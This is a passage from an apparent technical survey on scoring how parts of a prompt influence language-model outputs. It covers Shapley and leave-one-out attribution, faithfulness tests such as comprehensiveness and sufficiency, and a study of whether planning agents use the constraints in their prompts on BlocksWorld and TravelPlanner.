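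The two calculations are nearly the same, however. For example, the experiment contains 4,096 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the sum "2+2=3" is present. The sum's regression coefficient is the unweighted average of the 4,096 differences in outcome. A Shapley value averages the same kind of difference, but with weights that depend on how many other components are present. A high correlation between the two shows that the weights matter little, and comparing them would probably expose a mistake in the code. The correlation doesn't show that the components' effects are additive, or that the equation predicts the outcomes of individual prompts.

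The rule with two copies shows this, since its coefficients and Shapley values are identical even though the equation is wrong at every prompt. With three copies, any one of which is enough, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.7/3 = 0.233 and a coefficient of 0.7/4 = 0.175, but a ranking of components would hardly change. For GPT-OSS-20B, the two instructions with coefficients near −3 also raise the correlation, regardless of the other fifteen components.

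Predicting the outcomes of prompts not used in the fit would be a harder test, especially if some of those prompts had few components.

A single sum also can't show whether a component has the same effect on other questions. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of wording features on a wider range of questions. Seven models were asked whether a short list contained a given item, with 3,024 questions and 2,880 ways of asking each, or more than 60 million prompts in total. The models' accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%. Shapley values for the wording features differed greatly between models. For example, some models did better when the list came first and others when the item did, so a component's score on one model is weak evidence about its effect on another.

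### Sampling when there are too many parts

A retrieved document may have a hundred sentences, which is far too many to test every combination. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate model to a small random sample of combinations instead.

1. Generate an answer from the full document and keep its text fixed.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go, and compute the probability that the model would produce the same answer. Do this for at least 32 selections.
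3. Convert each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit the surrogate. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

A surrogate fitted to log-odds can no longer predict a probability above 1, because every log-odds value converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Redundancy still causes errors. For the two copies of a rule, this surrogate predicts a compliance of 0.38 when neither copy is present, but the true value is 0.2.

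One example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues has 98 sentences and only 32 selections, so there are more coefficients than results. They handle this with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Lasso works well when an answer depends on only a few sentences, and in this example two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

They tested the method on question answering and summarising with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 selections, the method matched or beat leave-one-out scores at finding the sentences whose removal made the original answer less likely. The surrogate predicted the effects of removals less well when the components were single words. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do. A developer who wants a score for each word of a short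 instruction faces both problems.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes several ways to compute leave-one-out scores with less compute, such as using a smaller model, though the smaller model's scores match the original's less closely. These methods don't help with repeated text, because the leave-one-out score for one of two copies is still 0. *AttriBoT* also presents ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out scores, which is accurate only if the effects of the prompt parts are additive. For repeated text, ContextCite should give each copy a positive score rather than 0.

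Chang and colleagues' method searches for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original answer, where the user chooses k. With 50 tokens and k = 5, there are more than two million possible groups, so the method cannot try them all. Instead, it computes gradients once and starts with the k tokens with the largest gradients. It then swaps one token in the group for one outside, keeps the swap if the probability falls, and repeats.

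This can find "doctor" and "patient" together, but it may still fail when a rule is repeated exactly. If neither copy of the rule is in the starting group, swapping in one copy doesn't lower the probability, because the other copy is still in the prompt. The method therefore rejects the swap and never reaches the group that contains both. In practice each copy probably has some small effect, which would help guide the search to both. With k = 1, no search can reveal the importance of a repeated rule.

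Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. It compares each new response with the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. The scores show which tokens affect the wording of a response. If a model breaks a rule in nearly the same words it used when obeying it, the measured change will be small.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler voting method. It stores a numerical summary of the text before each token in a document. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored summaries closest to the text before that token, and the document tokens that came next after those passages vote. Exact Shapley values for this vote are quick to compute.

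The values are exact for the voting procedure, which is separate from the model that wrote the answer. A token in the document can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. This suits the paper's purpose of finding the source of a name or number, but the procedure can't credit a constraint that shaped the answer without appearing in it. If a $500 limit led the model to a particular hotel, the sentence about the limit would get no credit for the hotel's name.

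### Token noise

Even accurate Shapley values can be surprising. In *Wait, It's All Token Noise?*, Mohammadi (2024) asked three Llama-2 models to choose between flight A, which cost $400 and took 7 hours, and flight B, which cost $600 and took 5. Mohammadi measured the probability of choosing A and replaced each absent word with an underscore.

On the largest model, the highest Shapley values went to "flights" and to the word "Flight" in front of each option's letter, rather than to the prices and times, which one would expect to matter most. "The", the first word of the prompt, scored almost as high as the price of flight B. Mohammadi uses the term "token noise" for this large influence of words with little information on the choice. The values come directly from the model's probabilities, so random sampling plays no part. A slight rewording that kept the meaning nearly doubled the probability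 of choosing B.

A 2026 revision of the paper finds the same pattern in newer models. Flight A now cost $200 and took 5 hours, while flight B cost $350 and took 2 hours. On Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two times accounted for only 11.2% of the sum of the absolute Shapley values. Across four models and three kinds of product, the median share for such details never exceeded 40.1%.

The models still used the prices and times. In ten questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, and every model chose it each time with a probability above 0.9. The shares are low partly because a Shapley value averages over many prompts that consist largely of underscores, and "$200" means little without the words around it. The next table shows three of the 49 components on Muse Glimmer, in log-odds of choosing flight A.

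| Component | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | Loss when deleted from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "or" | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |

In the full prompt, both prices mattered far more than their Shapley values suggest. But the underscores don't fully explain token noise, since deleting "or" from "A or B" changed the choice more than deleting either price.

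A Shapley value can also be near zero because effects in opposite directions cancel out. In a separate test of ten harmless edits, putting both options on one line raised the log-odds of flight A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it came after the other nine, yet its Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports each Shapley value with the effects of adding the component alone and deleting it from the full prompt.

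The result also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. On Qwen 3.8 27B, prices and times had a median share of 19.1% when every word was a separate component. Grouping the words into ten phrases, such as "costs $200", raised the share to 40.8%, but that figure included the words around the prices and times. The share was 64.7% when the four prices and times were separate components and everything else was in one group. This five-part division took 32 prompts per question, while the division into 49 words took 50,000, even with sampling.

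A sentence can also change how much other parts of the prompt matter. Mohammadi told Gemma 4 12B to answer as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying. The probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.915 to almost exactly 1 (from about 2.4 to 15.5 in log-odds). This description received only 12.6% of the credit. Within the flight question, the share of credit that went to prices and times rose from 21.2% to 45.8%.

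## How attribution scores are tested, and what the replacement text does to them

If an attribution method scores the word "or" higher than a price, either the model really depends on "or" or the method is wrong. There is no list of correct scores to check against, so researchers change the prompt and measure the effect on the answer. If the method has found the parts of the prompt that matter, removing them should make the original answer much less likely, and keeping only those parts should preserve it.

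### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An invented request has four sentences: "Find a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. Keep the bill under $500. We like old buildings. Thanks for your help." Given all four, the model names a certain hotel with probability 0.90. Method A ranks the sentences in the order they appear, and method B ranks them in reverse. The table shows the probability of the same hotel as an experimenter deletes sentences from the top of each ranking.

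| Sentences deleted | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each column is a deletion curve, and a good ranking makes it fall early. The average drop over the four deletions is 0.75 for method A and 0.35 for method B.

Two other measures use the k highest-scored parts:

comprehensiveness = P(answer given the full prompt) − P(answer given the prompt without the top k parts)

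sufficiency = P(answer given the full prompt) − P(answer given only the top k parts)

With k = 2, method A has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Keeping only its top two sentences leaves the same prompt that method B reaches after two deletions, so method A's sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Method B has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.80. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good here, but some studies define the measures the other way round. Rezaee and colleagues, for example, report how much of the answer survives, so in their tables a good method has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

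### Testing deletion with more deletion

With k = 1, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score of the top-ranked part. No method can score higher on this test than one that ranks parts by leave-one-out scores, provided the test uses the same replacement text and measures the same output. If the model reacts strangely to an underscore used as replacement text, the score and the test agree because they contain the same error.

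Removing several top-ranked parts at once is a stricter test than removing one. Leave-one-out scores miss a rule that is stated twice, and a test that removes only the top-ranked part (k = 1) can't detect this. A test that removes the top two (k = 2) can, because a method that ranks the two copies highest does better than the leave-one-out ranking.

A method can also do well by searching for words that score well on the test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, allowed several methods the same amount of computation, usually 1,000 passes through a text classifier. One method tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best test result. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A smarter search did better still. On one dataset its average sufficiency was about −21 percentage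 points, meaning the classifier's confidence was higher on the selected words than on the whole text. The search may have legitimately dropped evidence against the prediction, but it may also have found fragments that happen to raise the classifier's confidence.

Rezaee and colleagues use the term "circular evaluation" for judging attribution methods by the same token probabilities that some of them use to compute their scores. They prefer to have the model write a new text from the reduced prompt, then have a separate program judge whether that text entails (implies) the original sentence. Generating a new text also captures the prompt's indirect influence through earlier output, which rescoring a fixed answer misses.

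The prompts for this test listed facts about a person for the models to turn into a short biography. The table shows the gap between what survives when Llama-3.1-8B is given only the selected facts and what survives when it is given only the remaining facts.

| How the facts were selected | Gap by token probabilities | Gap by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the facts and the answer | 0.725 | 0.060 |
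| LIME, adapted to closed models | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' network | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| At random | −0.180 | −0.244 |

Word matching doesn't use the model, yet it ranks first when attribution methods are scored by token probabilities. Removing the fact that shares a sentence's words makes that exact wording much less probable, even if the model can express the same fact in other words. Word matching falls to third when the methods are scored by entailment.

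Removing the facts chosen by Rezaee and colleagues' network had a modest effect. The entailment score was 0.512 without those facts and 0.620 with only those facts. They explain that models can write plausible text from memory. If a prompt gives a well-known person's birthplace, the model may supply it even after the experimenter deletes that line. In that case, the test shows that the model didn't need the line, but not whether the model used it when it was there.

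Memory may not explain the whole result. Their entailment score compares only "implied" with "contradicted" and ignores "neither", so a biography that never mentions the birthplace can still score around 0.5. They also scaled the token probabilities so that an empty prompt counts as 0 and the full prompt as 1, which subtracts what the model would have written without any facts. On that scale, removing the word-matched facts left a score of only 0.197. The apparent effect of removing facts therefore depends heavily on the measure.

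Another weakness of the gap is that methods can select different numbers of facts. A method that selected every fact would preserve the whole prompt in one test and delete all of it in the other, producing a large gap without distinguishing which facts matter. Some of the random baseline's negative gap could come from selecting too few facts.

### Comparing methods that keep different amounts of text

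*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this problem in a test that Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. This "soft" test keeps each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, rather than deleting the top k tokens. If a token isn't kept, the test sets its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) to zeros. The test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

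soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D₁)/D₀, or 0 if that is negative

soft comprehensiveness = D₂/D₀

D₀ is the distance between the probabilities for the full prompt and those for a prompt of zeros. D₁ is the distance after keeping tokens according to their scores, and D₂ is the distance after removing them according to their scores. Higher is better for both measures.

The average score determines how many tokens the test keeps or removes. If method A's scores average 0.1 and method B's average 0.4, the sufficiency test keeps 10 tokens in 100 for A and 40 for B. B's prompt keeps more of the original text, so its output will usually be closer to the original output. The comprehensiveness test removes 40 tokens for B and only 10 for A, which favours B again. B can therefore do better on both tests without identifying the important tokens any more accurately.

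This happened with film reviews and Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept about 20 and a method called value zeroing kept 8. Random scores came second of eight on sufficiency, with 0.132, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power α and chooses α separately for each method, so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

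average of (scoreᵢ)^α = π

Suppose method A gives the tokens of a four-token prompt scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A's scores are the squares of B's, so both methods rank the tokens identically, but the original test keeps 1.22 tokens on average for A and 1.8 for B. With π = 0.45, α is ½ for A and 1 for B, which gives both methods the same scores, and so the same result, without changing the order of the tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

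After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for the film reviews, with both Llama and Mistral-7B, another small model. Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine methods on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, but it kept first place on comprehensiveness for both models.

Grad-ELLM's first place is less secure than it looks. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried several settings for how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM draws on and chose between them using these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. For one of the two models, the lead also depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where every method's comprehensiveness was between 1.56 and 2.40. On average across the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth for that model, behind value zeroing, raw attention weights and a gradient method called DeepLIFT.

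A comprehensiveness above 1 means that zeroing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing all of them. Lost information can't easily explain this, but an abnormal response to a partly erased prompt can. On short film-review sentences, random scores ranked first on comprehensiveness for one model and second for the other. The correction equalises how much text the methods keep, but, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, the model still receives zeros where it would normally receive words.

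### Inputs unlike anything in training

The same problem occurs with tabular data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The training data had none, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate, and the importance score includes those predictions.

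One simulation generated data from a known formula with ten features. Five of them had the same effect on the outcome, so they should have ranked equally. Permutation importance ranked them equally when all ten features were independent. When two of the five were strongly correlated, it ranked that pair above the other three for random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger true effect. Linear models kept the correct order because they extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear. The error requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and both are present when a language model processes a prompt.

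Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing a column's new value from those that are plausible given the other columns, or retraining the model without that column. Drawing plausible values needs a second model of how the columns depend on one another. Retraining requires a new model for every column, which rules it out for large language models. Both remedies give correlated features lower scores, since one can substitute for another. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also recommends restricted alternatives. Its co-author Cynthia Rudin had earlier helped write the general definition of permutation importance.

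The usual objection to replacing words in a text is that the drop in probability mixes the effect of lost information with the model's reaction to unusual input. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. For a fixed model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the drop, and a model that treated the altered text as normal would be a different model. Their own argument is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned about the words, but a model's response to input absent from its training data depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights.

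They imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer for "excellent", one replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the two predictions. The training data contained no mask symbols, so the classifier never learned what to predict for one. The importance score for "excellent" therefore depends on an arbitrary prediction.

They also compared five ways to remove words from the inputs of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to classify sentences. They removed the same random words with each method and treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of stranger input. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method, and replacing them with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse.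 Averaging over plausible substitutes was often more than 10 points worse.

The result for substitutes is surprising because they produce the most natural text, but accuracy doesn't cleanly measure how strange a text is. If "The film was wonderful" becomes "The film was dull", the sentence is still normal, but the classifier's answer no longer matches the original label. The mask symbol's success may also not carry over to today's chat models. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text full of mask symbols, whereas an underscore in a system prompt is just an odd character.

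Hase and colleagues therefore recommend including masked copies of the training examples when training the model. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. Explanations also scored worse. With random search on one dataset, for example, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 points, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from the classifier reacting oddly to incomplete text. But this method requires access to the training process, and the explanations apply to the retrained model rather than the original one.

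### Better replacement texts and their costs

Someone who can't retrain the model can still choose the replacement text carefully. One option is to try several, such as a gap, a neutral sentence about the weather and a sentence saying that the budget is undecided. If they all change the hotel in the same way, the change is probably not caused by a strange reaction to one of them. Each extra text requires another batch of runs, and the results may disagree, as they do in the car-wash experiments described later.

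*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* gives a precise version of plausible substitutes. The score for a prompt token is

score = log [ P(answer given the prompt) / weighted average of P(answer given the prompt with a substitute) ]

The average covers every token in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns it in that position, given the words on both sides. For "$500", amounts such as "$400" would count heavily and "banana" hardly at all. A negative score means that the answer is more probable with the substitutes than with the original token. In one prompt, "Sentence" suited a small Llama model better than "Passage" as the label for a piece of text. After the researchers changed the label, the model's muddled reply became coherent.

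They compared this score with five other methods on seven prompts and six models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. It usually did better than the others or came close. But seven prompts are too few to rank methods, and the deletion test also worked by replacing tokens, so it is partly circular. In a separate, more convincing check, they put likely substitutes into the prompts and had the models answer again. The answers changed more often when the replaced token had a score far from zero.

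This method needs the model's probabilities, which rules out many closed models. It also needs a calculation for each token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt, though averaging over only the most probable substitutes would save much of that work. Predictable tokens get scores near zero, which is harder to fix. If a request states the $500 limit twice, each mention makes "500" almost the only plausible token in the other. The substitute is then usually "500" again, so the score is close to zero however much the model relies on the limit. Correlated columns lose importance in the same way when they are replaced with plausible values.

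A minimal edit, such as lowering the limit to $400, keeps the prompt natural, but someone has to write each edit and work out the right response to it. The edit also measures the effect of tightening the limit rather than of having one. A model might choose cheaper hotels whenever a request mentions a budget, regardless of the amount. Lowering the limit would then change nothing, although deleting the sentence would.

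### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a chosen set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

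The theorem shows that, for any reasonably varied class of models, one can't conclude that such scores predict a model's response to a changed input better than random guessing would, unless one makes strong additional assumptions about the data or how the model learned.

Two invented models show why. Each chooses a hotel according to the stated limit, and the baseline is a limit of $1,000.

| Stated limit | Model A's hotel | Model B's hotel |
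|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $780 | $780 |
| $500 | $450 | $450 |
| $400 | $390 | $450 |

For a request with a $500 limit, a complete method must give the limit a score of 450 − 780 = −330 in both models, since nothing else differs from the baseline. The scores are identical even though model A obeys a limit of $400 and model B breaks it, because the score measures only the difference in output between two particular limits.

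An experimenter who wants to know what happens at $400 can change the limit to $400 and run the model. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what people can infer from scores about how the model behaves on inputs they haven't tried. Directly ablating one component likewise shows, apart from sampling noise, what the model does when a particular text replaces that sentence in a particular request. The result doesn't cover other replacements or other requests, and anyone who reads it as a general statement about the constraint needs the kind of assumption that the theorem shows to be missing.

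*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that, for very simple functions, scores for single features fail even with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for whole groups can succeed. This favours ablating both mentions of a budget together over scoring them word by word, although the experimenter still has to know which words belong together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different features. If one model relies on the first mention of a budget and the next version relies on the second, a faithful ranking has to change between versions. An ablation can still be accurate for a fixed model, but the experimenter has to repeat it when the provider releases a new version.

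## Planning agents and their constraints in BlocksWorld and TravelPlanner

In October 2024, Xie and colleagues used ablation to investigate why language agents, which are language models that pursue a goal through a series of actions, make bad plans. They scored how much each agent's plan depended on the constraints. The scores were low, and they concluded that agents don't take constraints into account properly. But when they deleted the constraints from some prompts and had the models plan again, one model's successes fell by three quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the constraints hardly mattered.

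### The two benchmarks

In BlocksWorld, a model has to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks on a table. Planning researchers had used the problem for decades before Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) turned it into prompts for language models in *PlanBench*. The prompt lists four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) and the rules for using them. The model may pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block it wants to move. It may stack a block on another only if it is holding the first block and nothing is on top of the other block.

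The prompt then gives the starting position and the goal. In one example, the blue block is on the orange block and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. A correct plan unstacks the blue block, puts it down, picks up the orange block and stacks it on the blue one. A program checks that every step is legal and that the plan reaches the goal, so a plan can pass even if it has unnecessary steps.

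The other benchmark, *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each request states "hard" constraints, which always include a budget and in many cases also restrict the room type, food or transport. A plan must also meet eight "commonsense" constraints that the request doesn't mention, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds. GPT-4, the best model at the time, had a rate of 0.6%.

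Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request. The researchers then reset each budget based on that plan's cost, because the original budgets might have been too generous. A tight budget rules out many of the plans a model might write without considering the budget, so the model is less likely to comply by chance.

### What the researchers blanked

For the 2024 study of constraints, Xie and colleagues first had each model write a plan. They then computed how probable each token of that plan was, with and without one component of the prompt:

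score of component i for plan token j = P(token j, given the full prompt and the plan up to j) − P(token j, given the prompt with i blanked and the plan up to j)

Teacher forcing means supplying the earlier plan tokens rather than letting the model write a new plan. The analysis uses only the scores for meaningful words, such as actions, block colours and hotel names. It covers only open models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, because the calculation requires probabilities that OpenAI's interface didn't provide.

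What they blanked differed between the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Blanked for the constraint score | Blanked for the question score |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | The list of rules | The problem to solve |
| TravelPlanner | The attributes, such as price, of the items in the model's plan | The user's request, including the budget |

In the TravelPlanner experiments, the prompt contained all the information about flights, hotels and restaurants, so the models didn't have to search for it. The constraint score was computed by blanking the listed price of the hotel the model had chosen. The user's budget was left in because it is part of the question. The score therefore measures whether a hotel's price affected the choice of that hotel, and the budget's influence can be larger or smaller.

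A model that always picks the cheapest hotel depends on prices but may ignore the budget. A model can also follow the budget without depending much on the price of the hotel it picks. Suppose a user wants to spend at most $100 a night and the prompt lists two hotels, at $90 and $400. A model that follows the budget picks the $90 hotel. When the experimenter blanks that price, the model may still pick the same hotel because the other one is too expensive, so the price scores close to zero.

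### Low scores for constraints

All the constraint scores were below 25 on a scale with a maximum of 100. Xie and colleagues divided each score by the largest absolute score along the relevant dimension so that they could compare models. A score of 25 therefore means a quarter of that largest score, not that the constraints determined a quarter of the plan. If the rules have a raw score of 0.1 and the largest raw score is 0.5, the rules get 20. If the largest is 0.2, they get 50, even though the rules affect the plan just as much. Xie and colleagues warn that the absolute value doesn't directly determine performance.

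The score for Qwen2-7B on BlocksWorld was negative, which means the rules made its plans less probable on average. The paper interprets this to mean that constraints can distract weaker models.

They also looked at individual rules. When Llama3.1-70B unstacks a block, for instance, the rule for unstacking should have a clearly positive score, but it scored only 0.0188. They then added a human-written summary of the rules, which they call episodic memory, to the prompt, and the part about unstacking scored 0.1954. They suggest that the summary supplies information the model had overlooked.

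In both benchmarks, the question's score and the models' success rates fell as plans grew longer. Xie and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the goal.

There is a good case for their view of constraints. Every TravelPlanner request has a budget, so a competent planner should take prices into account. Yet for Llama3.1-70B, cuisine was the only attribute with a visible effect on the choice of items. Since the method could detect the influence of cuisine, the low score for price is harder to dismiss as a flaw in the method. The model's failures also fit this view, as it met 82.8% of the commonsense constraints but only 33.1% of the hard ones, which vary from request to request. Models also did better on BlocksWorld when the prompt restated its rules in other words, which should help little if a model already uses the rules fully.

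The tenfold difference for unstacking is weaker evidence than it appears, because the summary also changed the wording. One of its lines allows the model to pick up or unstack a block only if the block is "clear and on the table". Taken literally, this forbids unstacking, since a block on top of another isn't on the table. A later line describes unstacking correctly. The higher score shows that the summary influenced the plan more, but a misleading sentence can also influence a plan. The original rule also overlaps with the list of actions, which already describes unstacking as taking a block off another block, and such redundancy lowers a leave-one-out score.

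Another problem is that the scored plans are the model's own, and most of Llama3.1-70B's plans for BlocksWorld fail. Suppose such a plan contains an illegal step to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and deleting the rules raises that probability to 0.7. The rules then score −0.2 for that step, even though they made the illegal step less likely. Averaging over legal and illegal steps can therefore produce a low score for rules that the model does use. Scoring legal and illegal steps separately would avoid this.

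### Deleting the rules altogether

Xie and colleagues also removed the rules from the BlocksWorld prompts and had several models write new plans. The table shows the share of problems solved. Two models appear twice because Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned them (trained them further) on solved examples.

| Model | With the rules | Without the rules | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
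| Llama3.1-70B | 38.8% | 9.8% | −29.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 48.4% | 45.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.4% | 3.6% | +1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 45.4% | 45.4% | 0 |

On the 500-problem validation set, Llama3.1-70B went from 194 correct plans to 49. It depended heavily on the rules, even though its constraint score was below 25.

Qwen2-7B solved 12 problems with the rules and 18 without them. The paper presents this result as support for the model's negative score, but a difference of six could easily be chance. Llama3.1-8B solved three problems either way, which is too few to show whether the rules affected its plans. A model that can't solve the problems will fail with or without the rules, even if the rules improve some of its steps.

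A low score and a large loss are compatible because a plan fails if any step fails. Suppose that plans have six independent steps, each equally likely to be right. To succeed 38.8% of the time, a model has to get each step right with probability 0.854 (0.854⁶ = 0.388). To succeed 9.8% of the time, it needs 0.679. Under these assumptions, the rules raise the chance of a correct step by 17.5 percentage points and account for three quarters of the successful plans. Xie and colleagues' rescaled scores aren't directly comparable with the 17.5-point figure, but a component with a modest effect on each step can still have a large effect on whether the plan works.

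The removal test deletes all the rules at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. It also doesn't show whether Llama3.1-70B would follow an unusual rule, since without the list the model has to infer the standard rules from the names of the actions.

### Rules absorbed in training

Fine-tuning on 100 solved BlocksWorld problems raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 2.4% to 45.4%, and deleting the rules from the prompt afterwards did not change that rate. Xie and colleagues infer that the model had learned the rules in training and no longer needed them in the prompt. Consistent with this, the rules had small or negative attribution scores for both fine-tuned models.

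Adding the summary of the rules lowered the fine-tuned models' scores, from 45.4% to 43.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 48.4% to 36.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Xie and colleagues suspect that the redundant text disrupts the models' decisions. Alternatively, the fine-tuned models may have become used to one form of prompt and done worse on any other. Adding an irrelevant summary of the same length would test this.

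Absorption is the most natural explanation for the identical success rates, and it would be a clear case of a model complying with constraints without using them. But the rules may still have had an effect, because Qwen2-7B could have solved a different set of 227 problems each time.

A model that has absorbed the rules, rather than reading them from the prompt, is likely to go wrong when the rules change. If a developer forbids putting any block down next to a red one, for example, the model may produce illegal plans. Xie and colleagues didn't run a test of this kind on BlocksWorld, although it would show whether a model reads the rules or has absorbed them.

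TravelPlanner comes closer to such a test because its hard constraints differ between requests, so a model can't learn them in advance. Fine-tuning raised the share of GPT-4o's plans that met all the commonsense constraints from 31.1% to 68.9%. The share that met all the hard constraints rose much less, from 31.1% to 39.4%, and for GPT-4o mini it fell from 20.0% to 17.2%. Xie and colleagues compare this to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up fixed patterns that work on its training problems instead of solving each new problem.

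That reading is reasonable, but a model can miss a budget without ignoring it. It might choose cheaper hotels because of the budget and then add up the bill incorrectly. Fixed rules such as not repeating a restaurant may also be easier to follow than a limit on total spending, which depends on every item in the plan. Training can also aim to make a model depend more on the constraints in its prompt, which is the opposite of absorption.

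### Direct and total effects

With teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the earlier steps of a plan, so a rule cannot affect a later step by changing the ones before it. The scores therefore measure a component's direct effect on a step, which is its influence with the earlier output held fixed. The total effect is its influence when the model writes the whole output again.

In an invented example, blocks A and B are on the table and the goal is to put A on B. The correct plan is "pick up A", then "stack A on B". Without the rules, the model often starts with "stack A on B", which is illegal because the hand is empty.

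| Probability | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" as the first step | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| "Stack A on B" after "pick up A" | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The whole plan | 0.931 | 0.388 |

Once "pick up A" is in the plan, there is little left to do except stack A on B. The direct effect of the rules on that step is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01, so the rules appear unused.

To get the total effect, let the model start again. If "stack A on B" comes second only when the model has picked up A first, its probability as the second step is 0.931 with the rules and 0.388 without them. The total effect is 0.543. It divides into two parts:

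total effect = (0.95 − 0.40) × 0.98 + 0.40 × (0.98 − 0.97) = 0.539 + 0.004

The 0.539 comes from the change in the first step, and the 0.004 is the direct effect weighted by how often the model reaches that point without the rules. So the rules affect stacking almost entirely through the decision to pick up A, which teacher forcing holds fixed.

The teacher-forced scores do record that influence at the first step, where the rules score 0.55. In fact, no information about the probability of this plan is lost if one uses logarithms and adds up the steps:

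ln(0.95/0.40) + ln(0.98/0.97) = ln(0.931/0.388) = 0.875

Averaging the scores or looking at one step by itself makes the effect hard to see. The average over the two steps is 0.28. Adding four more steps that followed as naturally as the stacking did, each with a score of 0.01, would lower the average to 0.10, but the rules would still raise the probability of the whole plan by more than 0.5.

Hotel names cause the same problem in TravelPlanner. One accommodation in the prompt's worked example is "Pure luxury one bdrm + sofa bed on Central Park". Once a model has written "Pure luxury", the rest is mostly copying. Suppose the name has ten tokens, and blanking the price lowers the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 without changing the probabilities of the others. The price largely determined the choice, but its average score over the name is only 0.06. The score for the first token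 that distinguishes the hotel from the other options would be more informative.

The same explanation could account for the question's falling influence. In the worked example, the traveller stays at the same accommodation on both nights, so the second night's entry repeats a name already in the plan. The request may have determined the first night's choice, but it has little direct effect on the second night's entry. A longer plan gives the model more of this earlier text to draw on, so the question's score can fall even if the model never loses track of the goal.

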